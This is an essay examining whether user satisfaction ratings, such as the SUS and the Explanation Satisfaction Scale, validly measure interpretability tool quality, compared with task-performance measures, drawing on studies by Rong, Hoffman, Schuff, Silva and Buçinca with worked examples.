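# Whether user satisfaction is a valid measure of interpretability tool quality

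## What is measured, and what makes a measure valid

An interpretability tool is software that shows a person something about how an AI model produces its output. Developers use such tools to look for faults in a model, and people who receive a model's advice use them to decide when to follow it. Suppose a team choosing between two tools gives each one to a group of colleagues, asks for ratings at the end, and finds that the colleagues like the first tool better. Whether this shows that the first tool is better depends on what the team wants the tool for and on what makes a rating go up or down.

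The two tools might work quite differently. Suppose a model labels film reviews positive or negative. One kind of tool highlights the parts of the input that mattered. LIME, for example, removes words from a review at random, records how the model's output changes, fits a simple weighted sum to those changes and colours each word by its weight. If "tedious" is deep red, the user concludes that the model relied on that word. Another kind of tool displays model internals, the quantities the model computes between input and output. It might draw a grid with a column for each word and a row for each layer, where a darker cell means that a chosen unit in that layer has a stronger response, or activation. The grid is harder to read than the coloured review, but a user who can read it may learn at which layer the response to "tedious" first appears, which LIME cannot show.

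### What researchers record

*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 97 papers that tested explanations of AI models on people, drawn from five years of the main conferences on machine learning and human-computer interaction. It grouped the measures into trust, understanding, usability, and the joint performance of person and model. For a team choosing a tool, it matters more whether a measure is a self-report, in which users state an opinion, or an observation of what users do.

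| Measure | What a study records | Self-report or observed |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | How much users like the tool, or how content they are with it, on a rating scale | Self-report |
| Stated preference | Which of two or more tools users say they would choose | Self-report |
| Trust | Agreement with a statement such as "I trust the system's decision", or how often users go along with the model | Either |
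| Self-rated understanding | How well users say they understand the model | Self-report |
| Mental demand | How hard users say they had to think | Usually self-report |
| Speed | Time to finish a task | Observed |
| Accuracy | Share of answers that are right | Observed |
| Error detection | Bugs found, biases noticed, wrong outputs caught | Observed |

Task performance consists of speed, accuracy and error detection, and measuring it requires a task with a known right answer. Without one, a researcher can time people but cannot tell whether they finished quickly because the tool helped or because they gave up thinking.

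Researchers often measure satisfaction differently. Of the eleven papers that Rong and colleagues list under satisfaction in their catalogue of measures, seven used their own questions, on scales that ran to 5, 7 or 100. Two adapted a questionnaire from research on recommender systems, and two used the existing Explanation Satisfaction Scale. Satisfaction scores from these papers are therefore hard to compare with one another.

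Stated preference avoids the problem of scales, since the user only has to pick a tool, but her choice does not show how strongly she prefers it. Someone who finds both tools useless can still choose the less annoying one, and her vote counts as much as that of a colleague who could not work without it. Users also need to have tried both tools to give an informed preference. About 55% of the user studies in the survey gave each participant only one condition, which lets researchers compare average ratings but not collect informed preferences.

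Trust can be measured by what users report or by what they do, and the two measures can give different results. Rong and colleagues cite a study whose participants said they trusted the model but then did not follow its suggestions. A researcher who measures trust by counting how often users agree with the model will count agreement with wrong outputs as trust, although this is overreliance, which a good tool should reduce. Some researchers therefore count agreement separately for correct and incorrect outputs.

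Understanding can also be self-reported or tested. A questionnaire can ask people whether they agree with the statement "I understand this decision algorithm". A test gives them a proxy task, a simplified stand-in for real work, such as predicting the model's output. Studies mostly measure mental demand with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which people rate a task's mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, as well as their effort, their frustration and how well they think they did. One study in the survey used a behavioural measure instead, timing people while they memorised an explanation.

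The headings researchers use are a poor guide to what they measured. The survey's "usability" category includes both satisfaction ratings and the number of bugs participants found. Its "detecting undesired behaviour" category includes both tests of whether people spot a planted bias and questionnaires on whether the model seems fair. A claim that a tool "improves usability" may therefore rest on satisfaction ratings or on bug counts, and the reader has to look up which.

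The survey by Rong and colleagues suggests that the difference between self-rated and tested understanding matters in practice. They conclude that explanations tend to raise self-rated understanding, while the results on tested understanding are mixed. In one study, by contrast, showing people the model's workings improved their test results but did not significantly change how well they thought they understood it. In another, self-rated understanding fell once researchers asked participants to apply what they thought they knew. Rong and colleagues find that subjective questions and behavioural measures often correlate only weakly, and they advise researchers to collect both.

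This evidence applies less directly to tools that show model internals. Input highlighting and related techniques were the most common in the 97 papers. Displays of activations were rare, though one study asked people to predict activations and found that natural images helped more than synthetic ones. A weak link between ratings and behaviour among users of coloured text may not be equally weak among users of activation grids. It could be even weaker, because the grids are harder to judge, or stronger, because their users know more.

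### From answers to a score

Researchers who do use a standard questionnaire for opinions of software often choose the System Usability Scale (SUS), which John Brooke wrote in 1986 at the Digital Equipment Company. Users rate their agreement with ten statements from 1 to 5. The odd-numbered statements are favourable ("I thought the system was easy to use") and the even-numbered ones are unfavourable ("I found the system very cumbersome to use"). According to *SUS* (2013), Brooke's retrospective on the scale, researchers subtract 1 from the answer to each odd-numbered statement and subtract the answer to each even-numbered statement from 5. They then add the ten results and multiply the sum by 2.5.

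Suppose a user answers the ten items with 4, 2, 4, 1, 4, 2, 5, 2, 3 and 2. The odd items contribute 3 + 3 + 3 + 4 + 2 = 15, and the even items contribute 3 + 4 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 16. The sum is 31, and 31 × 2.5 = 77.5.

The multiplication has no scientific purpose. The ten contributions add up to at most 40, and Brooke stretched the range to 100 because managers at his company found a scale from 0 to 100 easier to understand. People have misread SUS scores as percentages ever since. In *SUStisfied?* (UXPA Magazine, 2011), the usability researcher Jeff Sauro reports an average score of 68 across more than 5,000 users and almost 500 studies. By his figures, scores above 79 fall in roughly the top 15% of products and scores below 51 in the bottom 15%, so our imaginary user's 77.5 is well above average. But those products were consumer and business software, websites and phones, and it is not obvious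 that a research tool for looking inside a neural network should be judged against them.

MeasuringU, a usability consultancy, found that 11% of researchers had forgotten to reverse the even items. With the answers above, this mistake would cut the even items' contribution from 16 to 4 and the final score from 77.5 to 47.5, moving the product from well above average to the bottom 15%. A reader couldn't detect the mistake from the final score alone, because 47.5 is a plausible score.

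### Reliability

A score is reliable if it is consistent, across the items of a questionnaire or from one occasion to the next. The usual figure for consistency across items is Cronbach's alpha:

α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

Here k is the number of items. If users who mark one item high tend to mark the others high, the variance of the total is much larger than the sum of the item variances, so the fraction shrinks and α approaches 1. The two are equal when the items are uncorrelated, and α is then 0. Sauro treats values above 0.7 as acceptable for opinion questionnaires and reports 0.92 for the SUS.

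That figure is high partly because Brooke chose the scale's items for their consistency. He started with 50 candidate statements and had twenty colleagues use all of them to rate two systems, one that everybody found easy and one that was close to impossible. He then kept ten statements whose answers correlated strongly with one another (between 0.7 and 0.9 in absolute value). HRI Scale Database's *System Usability Scale (SUS)* (2025), an entry in a catalogue of questionnaires at George Mason University, lists the original publication as reporting neither a reliability coefficient nor a test of validity. Other researchers supplied those later.

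High reliability also doesn't show what the items measure. Ten questions about whether a tool's colours are pleasant would probably produce an excellent alpha, but the team couldn't judge from the answers whether the tool helps anyone find a fault in a model.

Even a very consistent questionnaire gives an imprecise average if few people fill it in. MeasuringU drew repeated samples of five from a large set of SUS scores. Half of the sample averages fell within 6 points of the full average, and 95% fell within about 17 points. If a team gives each of two tools to five colleagues and the average scores differ by 10 points, the difference may be noise.

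### Validity belongs to a use

Validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support the interpretation of scores for a proposed use, according to AERA's *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), the reference work on the subject in American education and psychology. Under this definition, a questionnaire has no validity in itself, because the same scores can support one conclusion well and another badly. For this reason, the *Standards* calls the unqualified phrase "the validity of the test" incorrect.

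Kane, in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013), turns this into a working method. Whoever wants to draw a conclusion from scores first writes out every inference between the raw answers and the conclusion, together with what each one assumes, and then asks how plausible the assumptions are. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies the method to the evaluation of machine-learning models and points out that uncertainty in any of the steps carries over to the conclusion. For the team with two tools, the steps from "people rated the first tool higher" to "the first tool is more useful" look something like this:

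1. The ratings express what users think of the tool, and not what they think of the model or of the session.
2. The people in the trial judge tools much as the eventual users would.
3. A tool that users think better of is also a tool that helps them more.
4. Help on the task in the trial means help on the real work.

Each step can fail. Rong and colleagues describe how the first can fail for explanations in particular. A good explanation can reveal that the model is reasoning badly, and users who dislike what they see may give the explanation a low rating. Ratings also vary with the difficulty of the task and the user's familiarity with the product. In a study of 224 users of five websites, Sauro found that including one difficult task lowered SUS scores by 8% on average and by almost 20% among less experienced users. Repeat visitors rated websites 11% higher than first-time visitors did.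 If half the team has been using the first tool for a year, its higher ratings may partly reflect familiarity.

Most of the argument about satisfaction depends on the third step. How much that step matters depends on how the team wants to use the ratings.

If the team wants to find faults in the interface, it needs evidence that a low score shows what is wrong, and the SUS was never meant to do that. Brooke had video tapes of every session and watched them when a score was bad. Notes on where people got stuck are more useful for finding faults than any average score.

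A team may instead want to know whether colleagues will adopt the tool, and ratings are a more valid measure of that. In Sauro's UXPA Magazine article, SUS scores account for between 30% and 50% of the variation in the Net Promoter Score, a measure of how likely people say they are to recommend a product. But the Net Promoter Score also records opinion, and some of the overlap comes from similar questions, since the first SUS item asks whether the user would like to use the system frequently. A log of who was still opening the tool three months later would be direct evidence of adoption.

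Ranking tools by usefulness requires the most evidence, because the team would need to know that differences in ratings go with differences in task performance. Sauro says that SUS scores predict only around 10% of task performance. If he means 10% of the variance, as people usually do, the correlation is about 0.32. The figure deserves some caution because he was summarising findings on ordinary software and gives few details. Brooke also calls the relation modest, but this doesn't trouble him because he regards opinion as only one component of usability.

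One can therefore agree with Brooke that the SUS is a valid tool and still refuse to rank interpretability tools by it. Most of the support he cites concerns perceived usability. SUS scores correlate at 0.79 with one longer usability questionnaire and at 0.948 with another, which is good evidence that the SUS measures what such questionnaires measure. These correlations do not show whether people who like a tool catch more of a model's errors with it.

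Brooke's career shows how the right measure depends on what a tool is used for. Before he wrote the SUS, he studied displays for operators who diagnose faults in industrial plants, and decision aids for doctors. In that work he measured whether people reached the right conclusion with little effort and few mistakes, and gave little weight to their opinions. He began to collect opinions when he moved to office software, where a reputation for being difficult raised support costs and could put off buyers. Looking for a fault in a model seems much more like diagnosing a fault in a plant than like using office software.

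Research on first impressions gives another reason to doubt that a usability rating reflects what a tool does for its user. Sauro reports that people who had seen a website for five seconds gave it SUS scores statistically indistinguishable from those of people who had spent ten minutes completing two tasks on it. Brooke's account of the same line of research differs, so the detail is uncertain. He says the five-second scores match those given after extended use but, for unknown reasons, differ from those given at around ten minutes. In both accounts, people form an opinion almost at once and often keep it, though five seconds is too short to learn whether an activation display helps to find faults.

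### Agreement across users and agreement across tools

To test the third step, researchers usually collect a rating and a task score from each participant and compute the correlation between them. Rong and colleagues include this kind of check in their guidelines for user studies. The check is sensible, but it can answer a different question from the team's, as an example with invented numbers shows.

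Four people use tool A and four others use tool B. Everyone takes the same 12-point test on the model and then rates the tool they used from 1 to 7.

| | Task scores | Mean score | Ratings, in the same order | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 4, 6, 8, 10 | 7 | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 5.5 |
| Tool B | 6, 8, 10, 12 | 9 | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 4.5 |

Among users of the same tool, each two-point increase in test score goes with a one-point increase in rating, so the correlation between scores and ratings is 1 for both tool A and tool B. This is agreement across users, meaning that people who rate a tool higher than its other users do also perform better with it.

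Now pool all eight people. The mean score is 8 and the mean rating is 5. To get the correlation, multiply each person's distance from the mean score by the same person's distance from the mean rating, and add up the products. The sum is 16. The squared distances add up to 48 for the scores and 12 for the ratings, so

r = 16 / √(48 × 12) = 16 / 24 ≈ 0.67.

Tool A has a higher average rating than tool B, but A's users averaged 7 on the test and B's averaged 9. A team that picks the higher-rated tool therefore picks the one with which people performed worse. Ratings agree with performance across tools only if people perform better with the higher-rated tool, so that agreement is missing here, even though a correlation of 0.67 would look like strong support for ratings in most write-ups.

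Differences between people who used the same tool contribute 20 to the sum of 16. The difference between the tools contributes −4, because the tool with the higher scores has the lower ratings. The first contribution is larger, so the pooled figure is positive.

Ordinary causes could produce numbers like these. At any given test score, users of A rate their tool two points higher than users of B do. Among people who scored 6, for example, users of A gave it a 5 and users of B gave it a 3. The correlations are perfect because people have a fair sense of how well they did. The two-point gap arises because something about A pleases all its users equally, or something about B displeases all its users equally. A might have a cleaner layout, or B might show plainly that the model relies on irrelevant cues, which would leave its users better informed but less happy.

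The reverse can also happen. Suppose the test scores stay the same, but the ratings change to 5, 4, 3, 2 for tool A and 7, 6, 5, 4 for tool B. Within each tool, the people who did worst are now the most satisfied, and the pooled correlation is about −0.41. A researcher might well discard the questionnaire because of this. But B is the better tool and has the higher average rating, 5.5 against 3.5, so choosing between the tools by average rating would still lead to the right choice.

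Subjective and behavioural measures can agree across users without agreeing across tools, and vice versa. Which kind of agreement matters depends on the decision. Someone who wants to know which colleagues are struggling with a tool everyone already uses needs agreement across users, while a team comparing two tools needs agreement across tools. Rong and colleagues say that subjective and behavioural measures often correlate weakly, but they do not separate the two kinds of agreement, so their finding alone does not show whether ratings put tools in the right order.

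Agreement across tools is also much harder to establish, because the sample size is the number of tools. Eight participants give eight points for a correlation across users but only one comparison between A and B, and eight thousand participants would still give only one. Even if ratings had no connection with usefulness, the higher-rated of two tools would be the better one about half the time. Adding participants gives more certainty about which of these two tools people like and which works better, but it doesn't show that ratings would pick the better tool in the next pair, where the team may have no test scores.

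## The case for counting user satisfaction

A team can accept that ratings of two tools prove little about ratings in general and still count satisfaction, but defenders disagree about how much it should count. On a moderate view, satisfaction is one component of a tool's quality, and an evaluation that leaves it out is incomplete. Brooke holds this view, since he regards opinion as one component of usability. On a strong view, ratings can rank tools by usefulness, so a team without test scores can choose the higher-rated tool and expect it to be better. Anyone who picks a tool by its average rating relies on this view, even if they would not explicitly defend it.

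### Why satisfaction might count

The international standard ISO 9241-11 supports the moderate view. Its current edition, *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (ISO, 2018), which ISO reviewed and confirmed in 2023, defines usability as the effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction with which particular people reach particular goals in a particular setting. The contents list published by DIN, the German standards body, lists all three as outcomes of use. Effectiveness covers accuracy and completeness, efficiency covers time, effort, money and materials, and satisfaction covers people's physical, cognitive and emotional responses. An earlier edition for office screens (ISO, 1998) described satisfaction more modestly, as the extent to which users find the product acceptable.

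By this definition, two tools that let engineers find the same faults in the same time are not equally usable if one leaves the engineers tired and irritated. That seems right, and test scores would not measure the difference. But the definition does not support the strong view. If satisfaction reliably indicated how effective a tool was, there would be little reason to measure the two separately. Usability is also only part of what makes an interpretability tool good. A display of highlighted words can be quick and pleasant to use even if the model did not rely on those words.

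Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) argue in *Metrics for Explainable AI* that whether a statement explains anything depends on what the listener needs, already knows and is trying to do. They list questions that lead people to seek an explanation, including "How does it work?", "What will it do next?" and "How do I avoid the failure modes?". Suppose a user wants to know what would have to change in a film review for the model to call it positive, and LIME shows her that "tedious" weighed heavily. The highlighting may be accurate and still not answer her question, because she can't tell whether deleting that word would be enough. She is the best judge of whether her question was answered.

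Hoffman and colleagues separate the goodness of an explanation from satisfaction with it. Independent researchers judge goodness in advance, using a checklist of features such as completeness and sufficient detail, while users report their satisfaction after working with the system. An explanation can meet the checklist and still not help the people who need it. The case for counting satisfaction is stronger for complaints than for praise, though. A user who says that the tool didn't address her question is probably right, but one who says that it did may have received a wrong answer to it.

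User satisfaction also matters because people use a tool less if they dislike it, and so diagnose fewer faults with it. Suppose a developer has 100 faulty outputs to investigate in a month. Tool A reveals the cause in 80% of the cases he uses it for, but it is so tiresome that he uses it for only 10. Tool B reveals the cause in 40% of cases, and he uses it for 50. He finds 8 causes with A and 20 with B, although A would do better in a laboratory test where everyone had to use the assigned tool.

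Hoffman and colleagues suggest that the most powerful and direct way to evaluate a system may be to see how easily people can be persuaded to adopt it. They point to early programs for medical diagnosis. Doctors would not take a diagnosis on faith, so developers began to build systems that explained themselves. Hoffman and colleagues also concede that many users may adopt a system on the strength of shallow explanations. Wider use multiplies a tool's harms as well as its benefits. If tool B also sends the developer after a wrong cause in 30% of cases, his frequent use of it will lead him to pursue 15 wrong causes a month.

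Satisfaction may matter most for adoption when a good tool feels bad to use. *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) draws a parallel with a classroom study by Louis Deslauriers and colleagues. Students in active classes learned more than students in conventional lectures but felt that they had learned less, apparently because they mistook the extra effort for a lack of progress. That feeling can put students off a method that works, and teachers who looked only at test results would have missed it. An activation grid that forces people to think hard could put them off in the same way.

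The last argument is that exploratory research often has no known correct answer to test a tool against. A researcher who opens an activation grid on a new model may have no particular fault in mind and is looking for anything odd enough to justify a week of experiments. Her opinion of whether the tool gave her ideas may be the only evidence the team can collect the same day.

But the missing answer key is a problem for her opinion too. She doesn't yet know whether the pattern she found is real, and a display that produced exciting but spurious patterns might earn excellent ratings. A more patient team could record the hypotheses people form with each tool, then test them by altering the model. That is slow and expensive. The lack of a quicker alternative doesn't make ratings more valid, but it's reasonable to collect them in the meantime, perhaps from experts if their ratings are better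 evidence.

### The Explanation Satisfaction Scale

For satisfaction to count, researchers need a shared way to measure it. Hoffman and colleagues built one, the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. They reviewed the psychological literature on explanation for the attributes that seemed to matter: understandability, a feeling of satisfaction, sufficient detail, completeness, usefulness, accuracy and trustworthiness. They turned these into nine statements and later dropped one.

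Users rate their agreement with the remaining eight statements from 1 to 5. The first four are that the user understands from the explanation how the system works, and that the explanation is satisfying, has enough detail, and seems complete. The other four are that the explanation tells the user how to use the system, is useful to the user's goals, shows how accurate the system is, and lets the user judge when to trust it. Only one statement is directly about satisfaction. Hoffman and colleagues define explanation satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system, which is closer to self-rated understanding than to liking. A researcher could test the last two statements instead of relying on users' ratings. For accuracy, the researcher could ask users to estimate how accurate the system is and compare their estimates with the real figure.

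Hoffman and colleagues first checked content validity, which means whether the items cover what they are supposed to measure. At a meeting of researchers on explainable AI sponsored by DARPA, the American defence research agency, 35 people marked each statement as essential for measuring explanation satisfaction, useful but not essential, or not necessary. The answers give a content validity ratio, usually written as

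CVR = (n − N/2) / (N/2)

where N is the number of respondents and n is the number who support the item. The ratio runs from −1, when nobody supports the item, to 1, when everybody does. If 25 of 35 people support an item, it is (25 − 17.5) / 17.5 ≈ 0.43.

The average ratio was 0.60 among computer scientists but 0.43 among respondents with doctorates and among self-described researchers. Hoffman and colleagues cite 0.50 as the usual minimum but accept the lower values because their sample was fairly large. They also counted "useful but not essential" as support, so an item could score a perfect 1 even if no respondent thought it essential. The ratios show moderate agreement among specialists about which questions to ask, before any user had answered them.

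The dropped statement, that the explanation contained irrelevant details, was the only unfavourable one, and many respondents found it confusing. Without it, someone who agrees with every statement out of politeness gets a top score. The SUS offers some protection against this because it alternates favourable and unfavourable statements.

Hoffman and colleagues report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.86 alongside the results of the specialists' survey, and they describe no other set of answers before that point. If the figure comes from that survey, it shows that the specialists were consistent in how much they valued the items, but not whether users are consistent in how they rate explanations.

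They then tested whether good explanations scored higher on the scale than bad ones. Experts wrote good explanations of how cruise control works, how computers predict hurricanes and how phones give directions. The researchers wrote bad versions that were sparse and included irrelevant details and some false statements. Eight students and junior researchers at their institute rated the explanations, and the good ones averaged 42.75 and the bad ones 30.00. The difference is large, but with only eight raters it was marginally significant (p < 0.08). The printed test statistic, F = 0.455, doesn't fit that p-value, though 4.55 would, so a misplaced decimal point seems likely. The final scale has eight items worth at most 5 each, so its maximum is 40, and the raters must have used a different version to produce an average of 42.75.

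Hoffman and colleagues' evidence is narrower than their conclusion that the scale "is valid". Specialists found most of the items relevant, and a handful of people gave lower ratings to explanations that were bad in several ways at once. We can't tell from this whether the false statements or the sparse writing lowered the ratings.

Elsewhere in the paper, Hoffman and colleagues are much more careful about what satisfaction shows. They propose that satisfying explanations help users form a good mental model (their understanding of how the system works), which in turn leads to appropriate trust and good performance. They introduce this chain with the words "by hypothesis" and give researchers ways to test it. For example, researchers can ask users to predict what the system will do next and give their reasons, or to draw a diagram of how it works, and then compare the diagram with an expert's.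 Hoffman and colleagues recommend using more than one such method because the results can disagree. They also warn that people often overestimate how well they understand complex systems.

They do suggest that if a trial with 10 or 12 people shows that those with better mental models also perform better, later studies might measure only performance and skip the laborious analysis of mental models. But they never suggest that satisfaction could replace either measure. They hold the moderate view, so a team that cites their scale as a reason to skip performance testing has misread them.

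### A questionnaire that goes with accuracy

Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022) at Georgia Tech came closer to the strong view. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, they objected that the Explanation Satisfaction Scale was not designed for untrained users and wrote a 30-item questionnaire, drawing partly on that scale and on the SUS. Its items cover whether users could follow the system's reasoning, use the explanations and reproduce the steps themselves. The researchers present the total score as a common benchmark for comparing explanation methods across studies, but they leave validating the questionnaire to later work.

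The researchers tried it on 286 people recruited online. Each person answered fourteen multiple-choice questions that required common sense, such as which season would suit a hiker who likes cool weather and gets allergies when flowers bloom. A virtual assistant suggested an answer to each question and was wrong five times. Each person was randomly assigned to one of eight conditions. Seven conditions each came with a type of explanation, such as a decision tree, a table of probabilities, similar past cases, or a counterfactual, which described how the scenario would have to change to make another answer more likely. The eighth had no explanations. The researchers wrote all the explanations by hand rather than generating them with a model.

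People who gave higher ratings also tended to answer more questions correctly. The rank correlation was 0.15 (p = 0.01), so ratings account for about 2% of the variation in accuracy rank. Ratings correlated much more strongly with trust in the assistant (0.56) and with how socially competent it seemed (0.43).

The correlation between ratings and accuracy is evidence that the two agree across users. It pools everyone in the study, so differences between explanation types could have contributed to it. But Silva and colleagues found no significant differences in accuracy between the eight conditions, while ratings did differ, averaging 177 for counterfactuals and 145 for probability tables. Someone choosing an explanation type by its rating would have picked counterfactuals over probability tables without any evidence that people answer more accurately with them. With about 36 people per condition,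 the study could have missed a small difference in accuracy, so it doesn't show that the ratings were wrong.

Even the agreement across users may be partly an artefact. Participants saw the correct answer and a running tally of their score after every question, so they knew how well they had done when they filled in the questionnaire at the end. Those who had done well may have felt more kindly towards the assistant. A developer looking for an unknown fault gets no such tally, so her rating would lack this information. Conscientious people may also have read the explanations more carefully, answered more accurately and rated the explanations higher.

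Two results make it doubtful that the questionnaire measures the explanations themselves. First, people who had received no explanations averaged 158. If each of the 30 answers counts from 1 to 7, a neutral person scores 120, so these people gave fairly favourable answers to a questionnaire largely about explanations they had never seen. Second, the wording of the explanations affected scores. One group saw a table of probabilities for the four answers, and another saw a sentence such as "85% of experts agreed on this answer", which kept the table's top probability and left out the other three. The group that saw the sentence averaged 166, significantly more than the 145 averaged by the group that saw the table.

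### Better questions

Defenders of ratings can reply that results like these reflect bad questionnaires. Schuff and colleagues argue that when ratings don't match behaviour, self-reports may be poor guides to behaviour in general, or researchers may have asked about the wrong thing. Questions about trust or helpfulness don't directly address the ability that a test measures, and many researchers use a single question that nobody has validated. If a test has people predict what a system will do, the matching question is how well they think they can predict it.

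Schuff and colleagues built a scale to measure how predictable an AI system seems to its users. They asked 40 online workers what it means to understand or predict an AI system and wrote 60 candidate statements. Six experts reviewed the statements for relevance and clarity. Another 25 workers then put the statements into their own words and explained their ratings, which exposed ambiguous wording and left twelve statements. The final six cover whether the system seems predictable overall, whether the user has seen enough of its behaviour, and whether that behaviour follows a consistent pattern. This process was much more thorough than the work behind most ratings of explanations.

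For the first validation study, they invented a classifier that sorted coloured shapes into classes A and B. They made five versions, which differed in how many examples people saw and how random the classifier's decisions were. Each of 200 participants saw one version, predicted the class of three shapes and then rated the statements. Reliability was very high (alpha = 0.96). More importantly, the version people saw accounted for about a quarter of the variation in ratings (η² = 0.25). Six of the ten pairs of versions differed significantly, and the researchers had expected smaller differences between the other four. In this study, people's feelings responded to real differences between systems, as they must if the strong view is right.

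The second study used a working classifier that labeled restaurant reviews as positive or negative by adding up scores for their words. Another 200 people saw twenty example decisions, predicted the classifier's output on new sentences and filled in the questionnaires. One group saw no explanations, another saw heatmaps over the words and a third saw bar charts of each word's importance. Half of each group could also use an interactive version. Two further groups saw no explanations and worked with classifiers with added random noise.

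This time the simple correlation between feeling able to predict the classifier and predicting it correctly was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. Schuff and colleagues also used a more flexible statistical model, which fits a curve for each factor while holding the others constant. In that model, higher perceived predictability went with moderately better predictions (p = 0.01), while higher trust went with worse ones. People who felt able to predict the classifier also tended to trust it, so these opposite relations may have cancelled out in the simple correlation. The finding supports the claim that a closely matched question is better than a general one about trust. It is less useful to a team comparing average ratings, because the relation appears only after a statistical adjustment.

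Comparisons between versions of the classifier gave less support to the strong view. Noise made people's predictions significantly less accurate but had no detectable effect on how predictable they found the classifier. People gave higher ratings with heatmaps than with bar charts of the same information, but their predictions were no better. The heatmap result needs some caution because the statistical model also controlled for scores on a similar questionnaire, which correlates at 0.86 with the new scale. The raw averages might show a different pattern.

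Schuff and colleagues suggest that familiarity explains why the scale responded to randomness with shapes but not with reviews. People can tell for themselves whether a restaurant review is positive, and participants may have mistaken their own judgement for knowledge of the classifier. They had no prior opinion about whether an orange triangle belongs to class A, so they had to rely on what they had seen. Schuff and colleagues did not test this explanation directly. If it is right, better wording won't solve the problem, because most models that people want to understand work on language and images that users already have opinions about.

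Schuff and colleagues want researchers to measure both felt and tested predictability. Their noisy classifiers show why the rating is useful. A test alone would have shown that people predicted these classifiers badly, but not that they rated them as predictable as other people rated the noiseless one. This matters because a user who wrongly believes she can predict a model may not check its output, while one who knows she can't probably will.

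## The case for judging tools by task performance

Schuff and colleagues treat ratings and tests as both worth having. A stricter view counts a high rating as evidence of a tool's quality only if it predicts that the tool improves its users' performance. People build an interpretability tool to help someone do something, so the tool is good if its users do that better with it than without it.

Judging tools by task performance can account for much of the case for satisfaction. If a tool is so tiresome that engineers don't open it, they will find fewer faults, and a trial in which they choose when to use it will show that. But on this view, users liking a tool counts in its favor only if someone does something better as a result.

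Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, make the idea precise. They describe a decision task by the states the world might be in, the probability of each, the actions open to the user, and a score for every combination of action and state. The value of an explanation to its users is then

value = average score with the explanation − average score without it

Suppose developers judge whether each of several outputs is faulty and get one point for each right answer. If they average 0.70 points per output without an activation grid and 0.76 with one, the grid's value is 0.06 points per output. Their opinion of the grid doesn't affect this figure. The value can also be zero or negative. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of AI-assisted decisions in which explanations brought no significant improvement.

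### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts evaluations into three levels by who takes part and what they do. Much of the later literature uses its terms.

Application-grounded evaluation tests a tool by having real users do the real task with it. If the tool is meant to help doctors diagnose a disease, doctors use it to diagnose patients and researchers count the errors. A shorter or partial version of the task still qualifies if experts do it. Doshi-Velez and Kim also want researchers to measure how well explanations written by people would have helped. They consider good results from this kind of evaluation strong evidence, because the experiment directly tests what the tool is for.

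Human-grounded evaluation uses a simplified task, often with people who have no special training. Participants might predict the model's output from an input and an explanation (forward simulation), or say how the input would have to change to get a different output (counterfactual simulation). They might also pick the better of two explanations. So Doshi-Velez and Kim include stated preference, but only as a basic test of whether an explanation looks right to people.

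In functionally grounded evaluation, researchers compute a formal property of an explanation, such as how few words it highlights, without testing it on people. This makes most sense when earlier experiments with people have shown that the property matters, or when a method is still immature.

The simpler levels of evaluation are useful only if their results carry over to real work, which Doshi-Velez and Kim listed as an open problem. They imagined a large table with a row for each real task, a column for each explanation method, and the measured performance in each cell. Patterns in the table could show which features of a task matter, and researchers could then build those features into simpler experiments. But every cell requires an experiment in a real application. Four years later, *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of explanation methods for language models,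 noted that researchers in that field rarely ran such experiments because they took too much time.

### The food experiments

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compares two common shortcuts, proxy tasks and user ratings, with performance on a decision task.

One study showed people 24 pictures of plates of food. For each plate, a simulated AI judged whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients. It judged 18 plates correctly and 6 incorrectly. For half of the plates, it gave example-based explanations, which were four pictures of plates that it had supposedly classed as similar. For the other half, it gave rule-based explanations, which listed the ingredients it had recognised so that users could apply what they knew about fatty foods.

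Either type of explanation could expose a mistake. In one case the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and users could see this by comparing the plate with the examples. In another, it mistook apples and beets for avocados and bacon, and users could see this in its list of ingredients.

In the first experiment, people did a proxy task in which they saw the true fat content of each plate and predicted what the AI would decide. The researchers recruited 200 people online and kept 183, dropping those who failed attention checks such as naming the colour of the sky.

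In the second experiment, people judged the fat content themselves. The researchers recruited 113 people and kept 102. Of these, 18 had no AI, 19 saw the AI's recommendations without explanations, and 65 saw them with explanations. In both experiments, everyone who saw explanations used both types, so their preferences were based on experience with each.

| | Example-based | Rule-based | p |
|---|---|---|---|
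| **Predicting the AI (183 people)** | | | |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% | not significant |
| Correct predictions when the explanation was wrong | 40% | 41% | not significant |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 | 0.02 |
| Share who preferred it | 62% | 38% | 0.001 |
| **Making the decision (65 people)** | | | |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% | not significant |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% | 0.01 |
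| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 | 0.01 |
| Helpfulness (1 to 5) | 3.65 | 3.92 | 0.06 |
| Share who preferred it | 37% | 63% | 0.05 |

People who predicted the AI's decisions preferred the example-based explanations. Those who made the decisions preferred the rule-based ones, but corrected the AI's mistakes more often with examples. Buçinca and colleagues concluded that neither proxy tasks nor ratings reliably predict how people will perform on real decisions. They repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and report that the main results held.

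Effort may explain this result. Predicting an AI's decision requires studying its explanation, but someone judging a plate of food can skip the explanation and accept the recommendation. People in the proxy task found the rule-based explanations slightly more demanding (2.94 against 2.79 on a five-point scale). The printed p-value of 0.0006 does not match the test statistic, which implies about 0.006, but the difference is significant either way. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people making decisions avoided this effort by trusting the AI, and may even have taken the harder explanations as a sign of competence. They did not measure mental demand in the decision experiment, so this remains a guess, but it has encouraged interest in designs that force users to think.

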